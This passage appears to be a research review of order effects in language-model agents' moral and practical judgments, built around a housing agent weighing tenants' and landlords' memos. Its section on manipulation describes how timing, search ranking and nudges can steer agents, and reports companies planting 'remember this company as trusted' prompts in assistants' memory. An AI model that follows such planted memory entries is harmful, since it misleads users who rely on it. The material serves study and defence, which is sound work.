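A fair test of order sensitivity reorders only material whose order gives the agent no relevant information. Two memos qualify if different people wrote them independently, neither refers to the other, neither changes the facts or what is permitted, and nobody chose their order to make a point. The agent should reach the same verdict in both orders, apart from the variation in its verdicts when the order stays the same.

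Updates need a separate test, in which the experimenter varies the dates and the printed order independently. For a permission to publish landlords' names, four versions are enough:

| Printed first | Printed last | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| March: committee grants permission | May: committee withdraws it | Do not publish |
| May: committee withdraws permission | March: committee grants it | Do not publish |
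| March: committee withdraws permission | May: committee grants it | Publication allowed |
| May: committee grants permission | March: committee withdraws it | Publication allowed |

An agent that follows whatever it read last gets the second and fourth versions wrong, and one that follows whatever it read first gets the other two wrong. An agent that always refuses is right half the time, so the experimenter should report the "allowed" and "do not publish" cases separately. The experimenter could also add a version in which a clerk with no authority restates the old permission in June. This would test for the error that was most common in EAL-Bench's procurement and finance cases.

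## Whether reasoning and newer models reduce order effects

Order effects can be real mistakes and still be temporary. Many of the results so far come from small or old models, or from models that had to answer immediately, so the problem may shrink as models improve and reason for longer. But the effects may only change form, in which case a good result on one test would be weak evidence of how a model will do on the next.

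Reasoning could plausibly reduce order effects or preserve them. When a model answers at once, a pull towards the last option acts directly on the answer. A model that first writes out the case for tenants and the case for landlords answers from a context that includes its own analysis, which could weaken that pull. But the order of the prompt may also decide where the analysis starts, so the order could still affect the answer.

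### Reasoning before choosing an option

*Think Before You Lie*, from a team at Google DeepMind, tested how reasoning affects models' choices in dilemmas where being honest means giving something up. In one, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis, and the user loses a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000 by telling the truth. The model chooses between an honest and a deceptive option, labelled A and B in random order. In one condition, the researchers measured the probabilities of A and B immediately after the question. In the other, the model first reasoned for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences, or with no set length. They tested Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Olmo 3 models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, as well as Gemini 3 Flash.

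On average, the models favored the last option, so they were more likely to recommend a lie when it came last. More reasoning generally reduced this tendency, though the paper shows the reduction only in a chart and doesn't give its size as a number.

Reasoning also made the models more honest overall, especially when the deceptive option came last. This asymmetry could arise if reasoning both raised average honesty and weakened the order effect. Suppose a model recommends honesty in 90% of cases when the honest option comes last and 70% when the deceptive option does. Its average is 80%, and position shifts it by 10 points either way. If reasoning raises the average to 88% and halves the shift to 5 points, the figures become 93% and 83%. Honesty then rises by 3 points when the honest option comes last and by 13 points when the deceptive option does.

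The reduction does not show that the models weighed the reasons better. Another model read some of the reasoning with the decision removed and tried to predict the recommendation. It was right about 97% of the time when the recommendation was honest and 53% of the time, roughly chance, when it was deceptive. When reasoning changed the answer, the instruction to deliberate often changed it before the model had written any reasoning. The researchers suggest instead that deceptive answers are less stable, because rewording the question, sometimes with the options swapped, overturned them far more often than honest ones.

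Factual questions provide clearer numbers. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the correct answer to a multiple-choice question through all four positions. The table shows the gap in accuracy, in percentage points, between the best and worst positions in English:

| Model | Immediate answer | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
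| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Reasoning narrowed the gap in most of the models that had large ones, but the improvement did not always carry over to other languages. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.2 still had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese, and Qwen3-32B had a gap of 2.9 points in English but 29.5 in Arabic. Position had less effect on retrieval from long prompts. When the researchers moved one relevant document around a set of 20, the gap averaged 3.1 points in English across eight models, so this test showed little of the earlier weakness in retrieving information from the middle of a prompt.

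Reasoning can reduce order effects on questions with a right answer, because it helps a model find that answer and pick it wherever it appears. A close moral question has no clear right answer to find. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested choices that depend on preferences and found that reasoning often made position bias worse. On a scale where zero means no bias, the estimate rose from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.72 to 2.13 for Gemma 2 9B. For Qwen 3 8B, it went from 0.31 to −1.14, a larger bias in the opposite direction. The paper suggests that the written reasoning may rationalise the bias or make the choice depend on where the reasoning began. All four models it tested this way were small, with 8 or 9 billion parameters.

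### The order of a model's own output

A model's output becomes part of its context as it is generated, so the order of that output can matter too. An explanation can affect the verdict only if the model writes it first.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared these two formats on 100 unedited dilemmas from their Reddit collection. Models had to say whether the narrator, the other party, both or neither was at fault, or decline to give a verdict. Asking for the explanation first changed the following shares of verdicts:

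| Model | Verdicts changed | Dilemmas with any disagreement across three identical runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 27% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 30% | 9.8% |

Random variation therefore explains only part of the change. When models explained first, the share of verdicts blaming both parties or neither rose from 15.2% to 20.5%. Moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt changed about as many verdicts, 22.5% on average.

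When the researchers asked for verdicts in several different ways, four reasoning models (o3-mini, DeepSeek R1, QwQ-32B and a version of Claude with extended thinking) changed 19.4% of their verdicts. These models reason before they write any visible answer, so a lack of prior reasoning cannot fully explain the changes. Verdicts agreed across formats in 37.9% of cases when the model rechecked its conclusion under every format, compared with 76.2% when it never did. Hard dilemmas probably cause both the rechecking and the disagreement.

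*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner et al., 2025) found that models make different choices and give different reasons depending on whether they reason before choosing or explain their choice afterwards. The researchers gave a wide range of models 640 dilemmas about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should save. On a scale from 0 (always save the smaller group) to 1 (always save the larger), the average score was 0.79 when models reasoned first and 0.64 when they chose first.

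Yet models that reasoned before deciding appealed less to consequences. Reasons about outcomes, such as the number of lives saved, made up about 62% of the reasons given after a decision and 53% of those given before one. The rest concerned duties and rights, such as treating everyone equally. The researchers suspect that a model that must decide immediately relies on associations from its training, such as those about age or social status, and then justifies its choice by the outcomes. Reasons given before the decision also predicted models' choices better than reasons given afterwards.

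This is a large change in moral choices, but it is not purely an order effect, because moving the explanation also changes how much the model has written before it states its choice.

### What more reasoning leaves in place

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) uses the yes/no experiment described earlier to separate the biases that reasoning reduces from those it does not. Models often do not reason when asked to, which complicates the comparison. At its low-effort setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used no reasoning tokens in 96.5% of calls. With a budget of 8,000 tokens, it used a median of seven.

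At maximum reasoning effort, Sonnet 4.6 used a median of 656 tokens, and its pull towards the last option shrank from −0.13 to −0.02. Its pull towards the word "no" did not reliably change, so the model could still give conflicting advice when "Do you approve?" was reworded as "Do you oppose?"

Other models responded differently. Substantial reasoning moved the overall yes/no bias towards zero by 0.70 in Sonnet 4.5, 0.31 in Haiku 4.5 and 0.28 in Opus 5, on a scale where the largest possible bias is 1. In GPT-5.4 mini, the bias went from +0.01 with no reasoning to +0.19 at low effort and +0.11 at high effort. Reasoning halved GPT-5.6 Luna's preference for the "yes" verdict and made position matter more, but its overall bias hardly changed, so measuring only the overall bias would have missed both effects.

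*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) did not vary order, but its results limit how much reasoning could reduce order effects. Across 100 moral scenarios, switching on reasoning changed 1% of verdicts in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% in GPT-5.5, 8% in DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% in Qwen3.5. To make two conflicting verdicts agree, reasoning has to change at least one of them, so if it changes a share c of verdicts in each order, it can lower the flip rate by at most 2c. On scenarios like these, that limit would be 2 percentage points for Sonnet 4.6 and 18 for Qwen3.5. However, Sonnet 4.6 averaged only 33 reasoning tokens per call, compared with 2,639 for Qwen3.5, and longer reasoning might have changed more of its verdicts.

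Anchoring, one proposed cause of primacy, also seems to persist with longer reasoning. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested anchoring and five other biases in 30 business decisions on seven models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1. None of the models became reliably less biased as it reasoned more. Telling models to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring in all five scenarios that tested it, but five is too few to rule out chance. The anchors were irrelevant numbers, not early arguments, so these results are only indirect evidence about order effects.

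### Larger and newer models

Larger models are less prone to some order effects. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) had two Gemma 4 models judge which of two arguments was better, in both orders, for 15,000 pairs. The smaller model, which they call 4B, changed its preference when the order changed in about 30% of pairs, and the 31B model did so in about 10%. The larger model's advantage was mainly in consistency. When the models gave the same answer in both orders, they agreed with human ratings about equally often, 78.5% of the time for the 4B model and 80.4% for the 31B model.

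Training can produce the same kind of consistency. The researchers had the smaller model write arguments about dilemmas from classic novels and rewarded it for those it judged to be good. If its preference between two arguments changed with their order, they counted the pair as a tie. After training, swapping the options changed its verdict in 6.6% of 680 ambiguous moral scenarios, down from 14.3%. But its moral judgment did not improve. It still sided with whoever was telling the story in 44.0% of disputes (previously 45.3%), and it matched fables to their morals less accurately. When it again judged pairs of arguments, order reversed its preference in 38.5% of them, more than before training.

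Four worked examples in the prompt reduced the flips on moral scenarios further, to 2.1%, without any training. Arbitrary examples reduced them to 4.3%. A low flip rate is evidently easy to achieve, so it is weak evidence that a model has reasoned through a question.

A model's release date predicts its order bias less well than its size does. In Huang's yes/no test, the bias towards the last option weakened with each new Sonnet model, but with the letters A and B it was much stronger in Sonnet 5 than in Sonnet 4.6. Huang concludes that neither release date nor scale ranks the models by bias.

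Newer models may also look more stable than they are. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that 19 of 22 models tended to follow the moral rule in its basic scenarios, and that most companies' newer releases did so more firmly than their older ones. A firm preference can hide a bias that would show on dilemmas where the model's preference is weaker. Most of the 22 models still moved towards breaking the rule when the researchers changed the context. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) likewise found that newer models tended to accept moral views further from their own than older models did. Neither paper tested order, but both give reason to test newer models for order effects on dilemmas where their preferences are weak.

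The improvement is clearest for option order. Large reasoning models now show little option-order effect on factual questions in English, and some show little on moral questions. The improvement is less well supported for evidence order. The recency effect in guilt ratings was much smaller in GPT-5.2 than in GPT-4o, but that is one pair of models from one company, and both had to reply with only a number. Order still had large effects on recent agents that ran their own searches, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

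The comparison of verdict-first and explanation-first answers used models from 2025 or earlier, and it needs repeating on current ones. Researchers still need to test case order properly by presenting the same dilemmas in different sequences. They also still need to properly run the test that matters most for the landlord agent, which would present opposed moral arguments in both orders, with reasoning switched on and off.

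## How control over order can be used to manipulate an agent

Order effects matter more when someone can choose the order on purpose. Suppose a landlords' association learns that the housing office's agent leans towards whatever it reads last, and so submits its memo an hour before the deadline. This may change the agent's recommendation even if the memo contains no false statements and the agent also reads the tenants' memo. Checking the file for errors or missing evidence would not reveal the manipulation.

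Manipulating order leaves hardly any trace in the text, unlike making false claims or hiding instructions. Material has to arrive in some order, and a single run does not reveal what the agent would have concluded from a different one. A model that resists other kinds of manipulation may still be vulnerable to this one. Bansal and colleagues ran a simulated market in which businesses could fill their descriptions with fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors and planted instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all of these, but in some conditions it accepted the first offer it received every time, so a business could have won the sale just by replying first.

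### Which decisions order can flip

Suppose the agent rates policies from 0 to 10 and recommends any that score above 5. Its rating for publishing landlords' names, averaged over both orders of the memos, is 4.8, so it should advise against publication. If reversing the memos moves the rating by one point, the agent gives 4.3 in one order and 5.3 in the other, so whoever sets the order can decide whether it recommends publication.

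The same one-point effect does not change the decision on a policy with a balanced rating of 3, which scores 2.5 or 3.5 depending on the order. Order can flip a decision only if the balanced rating is within half the order effect of the threshold, which here means between 4.5 and 5.5. If the ratings of 100 policies were spread evenly over the scale, about 10 would fall in that range. Someone who always chose the favourable order could raise the number of recommendations from about 50 to 55. This gain is modest, but a manipulator can concentrate on the close cases, or soften a proposal until it is close and then choose the order that gets it recommended.

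Shopping experiments show how much closeness matters. In Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, agents running on 17 models opened two product pages and put one product in the cart, in more than 80,000 trials overall. In ordinary pairs, the products could differ somewhat in price and customer rating. The researchers then used pairs with equal ratings, and finally gave those pairs equal prices as well. The table shows how viewing a product first changed its chance of being the agent's choice, in percentage points:

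| Model | Ordinary pairs | Equal ratings | Equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | −10.5 | −47.4 |
| GPT-4o | −10.0 | −26.5 | −39.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | −38.3 | −23.5 |
| o3 | +13.4 | −1.2 | −4.1 |
| GPT-5 | +16.7 | −2.1 | −5.1 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +88.8 | +92.0 | +92.7 |

Order had a statistically significant effect on four models with ordinary pairs and on 13 with each kind of matched pair. The effect usually favoured the product viewed second. Among 30 people who judged the ordinary pairs, the effect was 4 points, too small to distinguish from zero. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the first product almost regardless of what it was. GPT-5 and o3 showed little order effect on matched pairs, so not every model is vulnerable when two products are nearly tied.

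The same trials tested nudges, small cues that steer a choice without removing any option. A typical nudge was the sentence "This product is a best seller!" under a product's name. Nudges raised o3's chance of choosing a product by 7.7 percentage points in ordinary pairs and by 48.4 when ratings and prices were equal. This is not an order effect, because a nudge adds a claim, but like order effects it is strongest when little else separates the options. It also shows that a model with almost no order effect can be easy to influence in other ways.

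### Ranking what an agent finds

One way to control order is to rank the documents or options that an agent finds. A search company could list stories about harassed landlords above stories about injured tenants without removing either.

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, measured how a product's position affected AI agents' choices on a mock shopping page with eight products in two rows of four. For each of eight product categories, they generated 500 versions of the page with random positions, prices, ratings and labels, and asked three models to buy one product. All three favoured the top row, but they preferred different columns. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner. The researchers estimated that moving it to one of the middle columns of the top row would multiply that share by about five, and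 that moving it to the top left corner would have only about half that effect. A seller whose product moved to the top row could roughly double its price without losing sales from Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, but could raise it by only about 17% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Labelling paid placements might not protect the buyer. The agents were less likely to choose products with a "Sponsored" label, but for two of the models this penalty was much smaller than the gain from a better position. The paper's estimates imply that if a product with a 10% chance of being chosen in the bottom row moved up a row and gained the label, its chance would rise to about 25% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 20% with GPT-4.1. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two effects would almost cancel out.

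More extreme cases appear in *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026), which had 28 models book hotels in New York. Five small open models chose the hotel listed earlier between 88% and 100% of the time, so whoever ordered the list could largely decide which hotel they booked. Order had less effect on the other 23 models, though some still favored one position. The Qwen3 models in this group, for instance, chose the earlier hotel only about 20% of the time.

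Newer models do better on short lists, but this may not carry over to agents that do their own searching, because the order of search results misled even recent models in Xiao and Yu's experiment.

A manipulator also has to know which position the model favors. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top row. A ranking tuned to the old version would have worked against its designer. Anyone with access to the same model can rerun the test after each update.

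### Speaking first or last

Someone who can't influence the ranking may still be able to choose when to respond. In Bansal and colleagues' market, replying first mattered far more than ranking high in the search results. They report that replying first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although for GPT-4.1 in the market for building work it was about 4.5-fold. They warn that businesses in such a market could gain more from replying faster than from making better offers. In a public consultation, an agent with the same bias would favour a landlords' association whose paid staff can respond quickly over a tenants' group whose volunteers write in the evenings.

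Speaking first can also help the side with the worse judgment. In the factual debates in *When Order Matters*, it helped the weaker models, though speaking last reduced the stronger model's influence less when its lead in ability was larger.

The timing of a single suggestion also matters. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) tested eight models on a game in which players chose between baskets of prizes and could spend points to see what was inside. In some rounds, a message suggested one basket and truthfully revealed the largest number in it. When the message came at the start, it suggested a randomly chosen basket, yet the models took that basket 62% to 99% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 37% for people. When the message came after the player had chosen, people switched 34% of the time. Most models still followed the late suggestion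 more often than people did, but Gemini 1.5 Flash's rate fell from 62% to 13%. The late suggestion always concerned a newly added basket, so timing may not explain the whole drop. The models are also old now, with o3-mini among the newest.

### Placing text in memory

Changing the ranking or timing of material only reorders what the agent would have read anyway. An attacker who plants a note in the agent's memory adds new material, which the memory software then loads into sessions the attacker takes no part in. The attacker therefore influences both what the agent reads and when, though the software determines the note's exact position.

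Companies have already tried to plant recommendations in the memory of AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts written for this purpose, from 31 companies. Most were hidden behind buttons that offered an AI summary of a web page, and they contained instructions to remember the company as a trusted source. All the companies were legitimate businesses, in fields including health, finance and legal services, and one was a security vendor.

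Microsoft counted attempts, whether or not they succeeded. It reports that their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some behaviours reported earlier. The report therefore shows that businesses want this kind of influence, but not how much they have gained. Other experiments suggest that a successful attempt could matter, because long persuasive exchanges can change a model's stated views and even notes from harmless sessions can mislead an agent later.

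### From products to ethical conclusions

Most of this evidence concerns products and facts. Choosing a hotel involves weighing one good against another, as a policy decision does, but it doesn't affect anyone's rights. A model may have learned firmer positions on rights and harms than on products, in which case fewer moral questions would be near ties. Moral questions could instead produce more near ties, because each side often has a serious claim.

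The closest evidence on values comes from the role-played political debates in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, where the first speaker's influence had mostly faded by the end. Whether someone could use order to change a current agent's ethical advice, and on how many questions, still has to be inferred from the shopping and factual results.

### Safeguards and their costs

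An instruction is the easiest safeguard to add, but it has performed poorly. Allouah and colleagues told agents to ignore the position of products, but the position effects largely remained, even when the agents read a plain ranked list instead of a page. In the basket game, neither step-by-step reasoning nor examples of human play removed the models' sensitivity to suggestions.

In the shopping trials, telling the agent what the user cares about worked better against nudges. When six models were told that the user did not trust expert recommendations, the nudges lost nearly all their effect. But the models treated such statements as all-or-nothing rules. When told that the user valued experts, they followed the nudge almost every time and mostly ignored price and ratings.

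Randomising the order prevents interested parties from choosing it, but does not make the agent's judgment more accurate. Among the ten close policies in the earlier example, a manipulator who always picks the favourable order causes about five wrong recommendations, all in the same direction. Random shuffling also causes about five, but they no longer favour one side. However, shuffling can give two identical applications different answers, which is hard to defend to the person who lost.

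Running the agent in both orders and averaging its ratings avoids that, but takes twice as many runs. For the landlord policy, averaging would recover the rating of 4.8, and the office could see from the gap between 4.3 and 5.3 that the decision was close enough for a person to review. Six submissions can be ordered in 720 ways, but six runs are enough to put each submission in each position once. Kireyev scored every hotel task in both orders so that a fixed preference for one position would cancel out of the estimates. This is good evidence that the method works for measuring a model's preferences, but weaker evidence that it works in live decisions. The method doesn't help if a model always picks the first option, because averaging then produces only a tie.

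None of this helps if the agent acts before all the submissions are in, so the office also has to set a closing date and keep the agent from reading anything until then. Shuffling is unsuitable for corrections and withdrawn permissions, because the agent needs to know their dates.

**Judging each submission separately** means giving each memo to a fresh session, recording a score, and comparing the scores afterwards, so that no memo can affect how the next is read. In Hämäläinen's test with job candidates, GPT-4o usually scored matched candidates equally when it rated them one at a time, which offers some support for this method. The remaining differences suggest that the order of points within a memo can still matter. Separate judging also misses connections between submissions. A session that reads only the landlords' memo will miss the tenants' refutation of its main claim, and two memos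 that cite the same study will both get credit for it.

**Recording where a memory came from** would let software give a stranger's note less weight than the user's own instructions. Identifying the true source is difficult in the cases Microsoft found, because the planted request reached the assistant as if the user had typed it, and a simple record would name the user. Source labels outweighed order in Fitch's experiment, so a false label could do more harm than a bad position in the order. Cerruti and colleagues tested a related safeguard, recording only what an authorised approver had granted, which helped in two areas and backfired in the third.

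Microsoft's recommendations include letting users inspect the memory, deleting suspicious entries and occasionally clearing the whole memory. Microsoft does not report testing whether users who read their stored notes find the planted ones. A planted note naming a company as a trusted source looks much like a preference the user might have expressed months ago, and the housing agent's memory may hold hundreds of notes. Clearing the memory removes the planted note along with the user's real preferences. A list of notes also doesn't show the order in which the agent will read them in a later session, so a user could approve every entry without knowing which one the agent will see last.

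## How to test an agent's values when order matters

Suppose a tester wants to know whether an agent favours publishing landlords' names, and always lists "publish" above "keep private". The agent's answers will mix its preference with any bias towards the first or second option, and repeating the question will not separate them. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, prove that asking in both orders does, provided position is the only source of bias. In simplified notation, t is the agent's preference for publication and p is its bias towards the first option:

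Publication listed first: log-odds = t + p

Publication listed second: log-odds = t − p

Log-odds are another way of writing a probability, in which 0 means 50%, 2 means about 88% and −2 means about 12%. Half the sum of the two results is t, and half the difference is p. Here are two imaginary agents:

| Agent | t | p | Chooses publication when listed first | Chooses publication when listed second |
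|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers publication, biased towards the second option | 1 | −1 | 50% | 88% |
| No preference, biased towards the first option | 0 | 2 | 88% | 12% |

A tester who always listed publication first would call the real supporter undecided and mistake the other agent's position bias for a value.

Each question needs to be asked in both orders. Measuring p once and subtracting it from later results would not work, because the bias can vary with the question. In *PRIMEAPE*, models that compared pairs of responses favoured the first by 0.20 when judging relevance but by only 0.06 when judging how natural the writing was.

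Forced choices also hide indifference. If an agent picks publication over privacy in 70% of forced choices, it may prefer publication 70% of the time and privacy 30%. Or it may be indifferent 90% of the time, prefer publication 7% and privacy 3%, and pick publication in 70% of the cases where it is indifferent. Zhang and colleagues prove that forced choices alone cannot distinguish these possibilities, so a value test should accept "about equal" as an answer.

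### Moral rankings that change with the order

*Do large language models rank moral values?*, from November 2026, is a good example of current practice because it presented every pair of situations in both orders. Each situation was a one-sentence description of people violating one of seven moral principles, including physical care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. Seven principles make 21 pairs, and six levels of severity give 126 in total. Five models, all with reasoning off, chose which situation in each pair was morally worse.

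The researchers tested whether each model's choices fitted a single ranking. A model that judges cruelty worse than cheating, and cheating worse than disloyalty, should also judge cruelty worse than disloyalty. They examined 60 groups of 21 choices, one group for each combination of model, severity and order. In 36 groups, the model's more probable choices all fitted a single ranking. Only eight of those groups also had a probability of at least 90% for every choice.

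Swapping the two situations changed the ranking, or the pattern of contradictions, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In eight of the 30, it changed whether the choices fitted any ranking. GPT-5.2 was the most stable model, giving the same result in both orders at three of the six severity levels. In one of the oddest reversals, Grok 4.1 Fast ranked a woman who swerves her car to run over a squirrel as the worst of seven wrongdoers. In the other order, it ranked her sixth worst, and the worst was a man who cancels a blind date as soon as he sees the woman.

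Random variation does not explain these changes, because the researchers read the probability of each answer directly from the model instead of sampling answers. But the 26 out of 30 figure may overstate how unstable individual choices were, because a ranking depends on 21 choices and changes if just one of them moves from 51% to 49%.

The researchers then averaged each model's choices over both orders and all six severity levels. Four of the five models now appeared to have a coherent ranking, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok, the averaged ranking did not match the ranking from any individual group.

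Averaging results across the two orders can also create a contradiction. Suppose the probabilities that a model judges X worse than Y, Y worse than Z, and X worse than Z are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 in one order, and 0.2, 0.9 and 0 in the other. Each order gives a consistent ranking, from worst to best: X, Y, Z in the first and Y, Z, X in the second. But the averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, which make X worse than Y, Y worse than Z, and Z worse than X. A tester should therefore look for a ranking within each order before averaging.

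### Models that grade other models

Many tests use a second model to grade the agent's written answers, which adds another source of position bias. Lianmin Zheng and others, who helped establish this method in 2023, found that strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, but that swapping the order of two responses could change the verdict.

Recent graders still have this problem, though its size depends on how researchers measure it. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far the first response's share of wins was from 50%. By this measure, the best graders had almost no bias, with gaps of 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, while the small model Qwen3 8B had a gap of 19.2 points.

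The share of verdicts that change is less reassuring. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that swapping two answers produced inconsistent verdicts in 25% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76% for Llama 3 8B. The twelve graders in *PRIMEAPE* kept their verdicts in only 64.8% of comparisons on average. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how eight leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6, judged where an advertisement should appear in a chatbot's reply. Even the most stable model reversed about a quarter of its decisions after a swap. Ad placement is largely a matter of taste, so changes in opposite directions may be common and cancel out in a measure of average bias. Some reversals may also be random.

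In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) argue that such figures make graders look worse than they are. They had models compare school texts for readability and student essays for quality. On readability, GPT-5.4 mini kept 96% of its verdicts when the order was swapped if human ratings of the two texts were far apart, but 66% if they were close. Reversing a verdict on two nearly equal texts does little harm to an overall ranking. Gemma 3 4B kept only 22% of its readability verdicts and GPT-5.4 nano kept 78%, yet their rankings agreed with the teachers' ranking about equally well.

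This is a good defence of graders that rank hundreds of essays, but it helps less with testing values, because an agent that acts on a single verdict has no other comparisons to cancel the error. The same experiment shows that a grader's bias can change direction with the task. Where swapping the two texts changed GPT-5.4 mini's verdict, the model had favoured the first text in 97% of readability comparisons and 3% of essay comparisons.

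A natural check for order effects is to show the grader two identical answers and see whether it picks one. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) did this with plain text, and the graders it tested always declared a tie. But their verdicts depended on order when only one answer displayed something that looked like citations. A grader can therefore pass the identical-answers check and still be affected by order.

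### What the usual remedies cost

The most common remedy, averaging over both orders, doubles the number of runs. Longer lists need more orders, but a few are usually enough. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) had models grade texts on a five-point scale and shuffled the list of score descriptions. For the models whose agreement with human graders improved with averaging, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement that ten gave, and five gave about 85%.

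A stricter approach counts only verdicts that are the same in both orders and treats the rest as ties. In *WARP* (2026), this left Claude Sonnet 4 with ties in 46% of comparisons. The consistent verdicts are more reliable, but they tend to come from easier cases. If the tester publishes only those verdicts, a model that contradicts itself on 46 of 100 dilemmas will look decisive.

Consistent verdicts can also be wrong. The model that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained became more consistent without judging any better, and according to a separate grader, it accepted the way a question was framed 4.3 percentage points more often than before. *J1* (2025) checks correctness as well as consistency by counting the comparisons that a grader gets right in both orders, but this measure can't be applied to most moral dilemmas because they have no agreed right answer.

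Scoring each item in a separate prompt avoids the comparison but produces many ties. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of responses. When GPT-5 scored the responses separately from 0 to 100, it gave both the same score in 59.8% of pairs. When it compared them directly, it declared a tie in 3.9%. Many of the pairs with tied separate scores had different reference scores, and direct comparison was right in 78.5% of those.

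The order of scores on a rating scale can also reintroduce position bias. In the experiment with shuffled score descriptions, Gemma 3 27B gave news summaries the last score on the list 31% of the time and the first 12% of the time. An unbiased model would have chosen each position 20% of the time. Reordering the scale changed which response ranked first for 15% to 41% of prompts.

The best default for a value test is probably to compare options in both orders, keep every result, and use separate ratings as a check. If the balanced comparisons and the ratings disagree, the apparent preference depends on the method. For yes/no questions, the tester also needs to reverse the wording, as in Huang's crossed design.

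### When one dilemma follows another

A test with 50 dilemmas can present them all in one conversation or each in a fresh session. In one conversation, each answer stays in the context and may influence the next. Opinion polls have the same problem. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) cites a 1997 Gallup poll in which 50% of people called Bill Clinton honest and trustworthy when asked about him first, and 57% did when asked about Al Gore first. Gore's rating was 68% when he came first and 60% when he came second.

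Few researchers have tested language models by presenting the same moral dilemmas in different orders within one conversation. The closest evidence on moral judgments comes from *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, which compared a continuous conversation about patients and scarce treatments with asking each question in a separate prompt. Average ratings of responsibility differed by 0.44 points on a five-point scale. Models chose to allocate a kidney at random in 83% of cases in the continuous conversation and 64% with separate prompts. That is a large change, but it could come from the earlier patients, the models' earlier answers or the length of the conversation.

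Zhang, Yu and Liu (2026), in *TPvG*, found an even larger gap between single and repeated choices. Eleven models chose how much money to keep and how much to spend on sparing another person electric shocks. They kept an average of £0.36 when they made one overall decision and £7.28 when they decided trial by trial. The question also changed, from what the model would do to how much it would spend on this trial, so the sequence may not be the main cause. *The Staircase of Ethics* (2025) gave models dilemmas in five steps, but the stakes rose at every step, so its results can't separate the effect of order from that of severity.

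Other experiments varied the order of questions, though not with moral dilemmas. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026), a survey about affordable housing asked about nearby and distant sites in random order. Order changed the estimated effect of distance in all four open models tested, while the change in people's answers was too small to distinguish from zero. When *CAPE* (2025) reordered a personality questionnaire, the profiles of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo stayed stable, but those of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B shifted considerably.

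A model's own answers can cause some of this carry-over. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, asked 22 open models pairs of questions on the same subject, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is mainly a hobby. He wrote the first answer for the model, as either "yes" or "no". Changing only that word shifted the model's answer to the second question. Suppressing one pattern of activity inside each model removed at least 83% of the effect. Most of the questions were not moral, and the models answered without reasoning.

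To find out whether judging a case matters more than reading it, a tester could show the model the push case without asking for a verdict, then ask about diverting the trolley. In a second run, the tester would ask for a verdict on the push case before asking about diverting the trolley. The test also needs dilemmas the model is unsure about. When Kang asked a small Qwen model questions in both orders, it answered with near certainty in 17 of 18 pairs, which left little room to measure a gradual shift.

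Testing each dilemma in a fresh session is the better way to measure a model's stance on it, because nothing carries over from earlier dilemmas. But a housing agent that handles 30 cases in one continuous session may judge the thirtieth differently than it would in a fresh session. A tester should therefore run the same dilemmas both ways and vary their order across the continuous sessions. With a fixed order, the tester couldn't separate the effect of a dilemma's difficulty from the effect of its position.

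### A protocol for an agent with memory

The following test measures how the order of arguments affects an agent's view on publishing landlords' names. It uses one set of arguments from tenants and one from landlords, of similar length and strength. They have to be fair to reorder, so neither can update, correct or answer the other. Three features vary:

- The agent reads either the tenants' or the landlords' arguments first.
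- It reads both in one context, or in separate sessions linked only by its persistent memory.
- It either gives a provisional verdict after the first set of arguments or does not.

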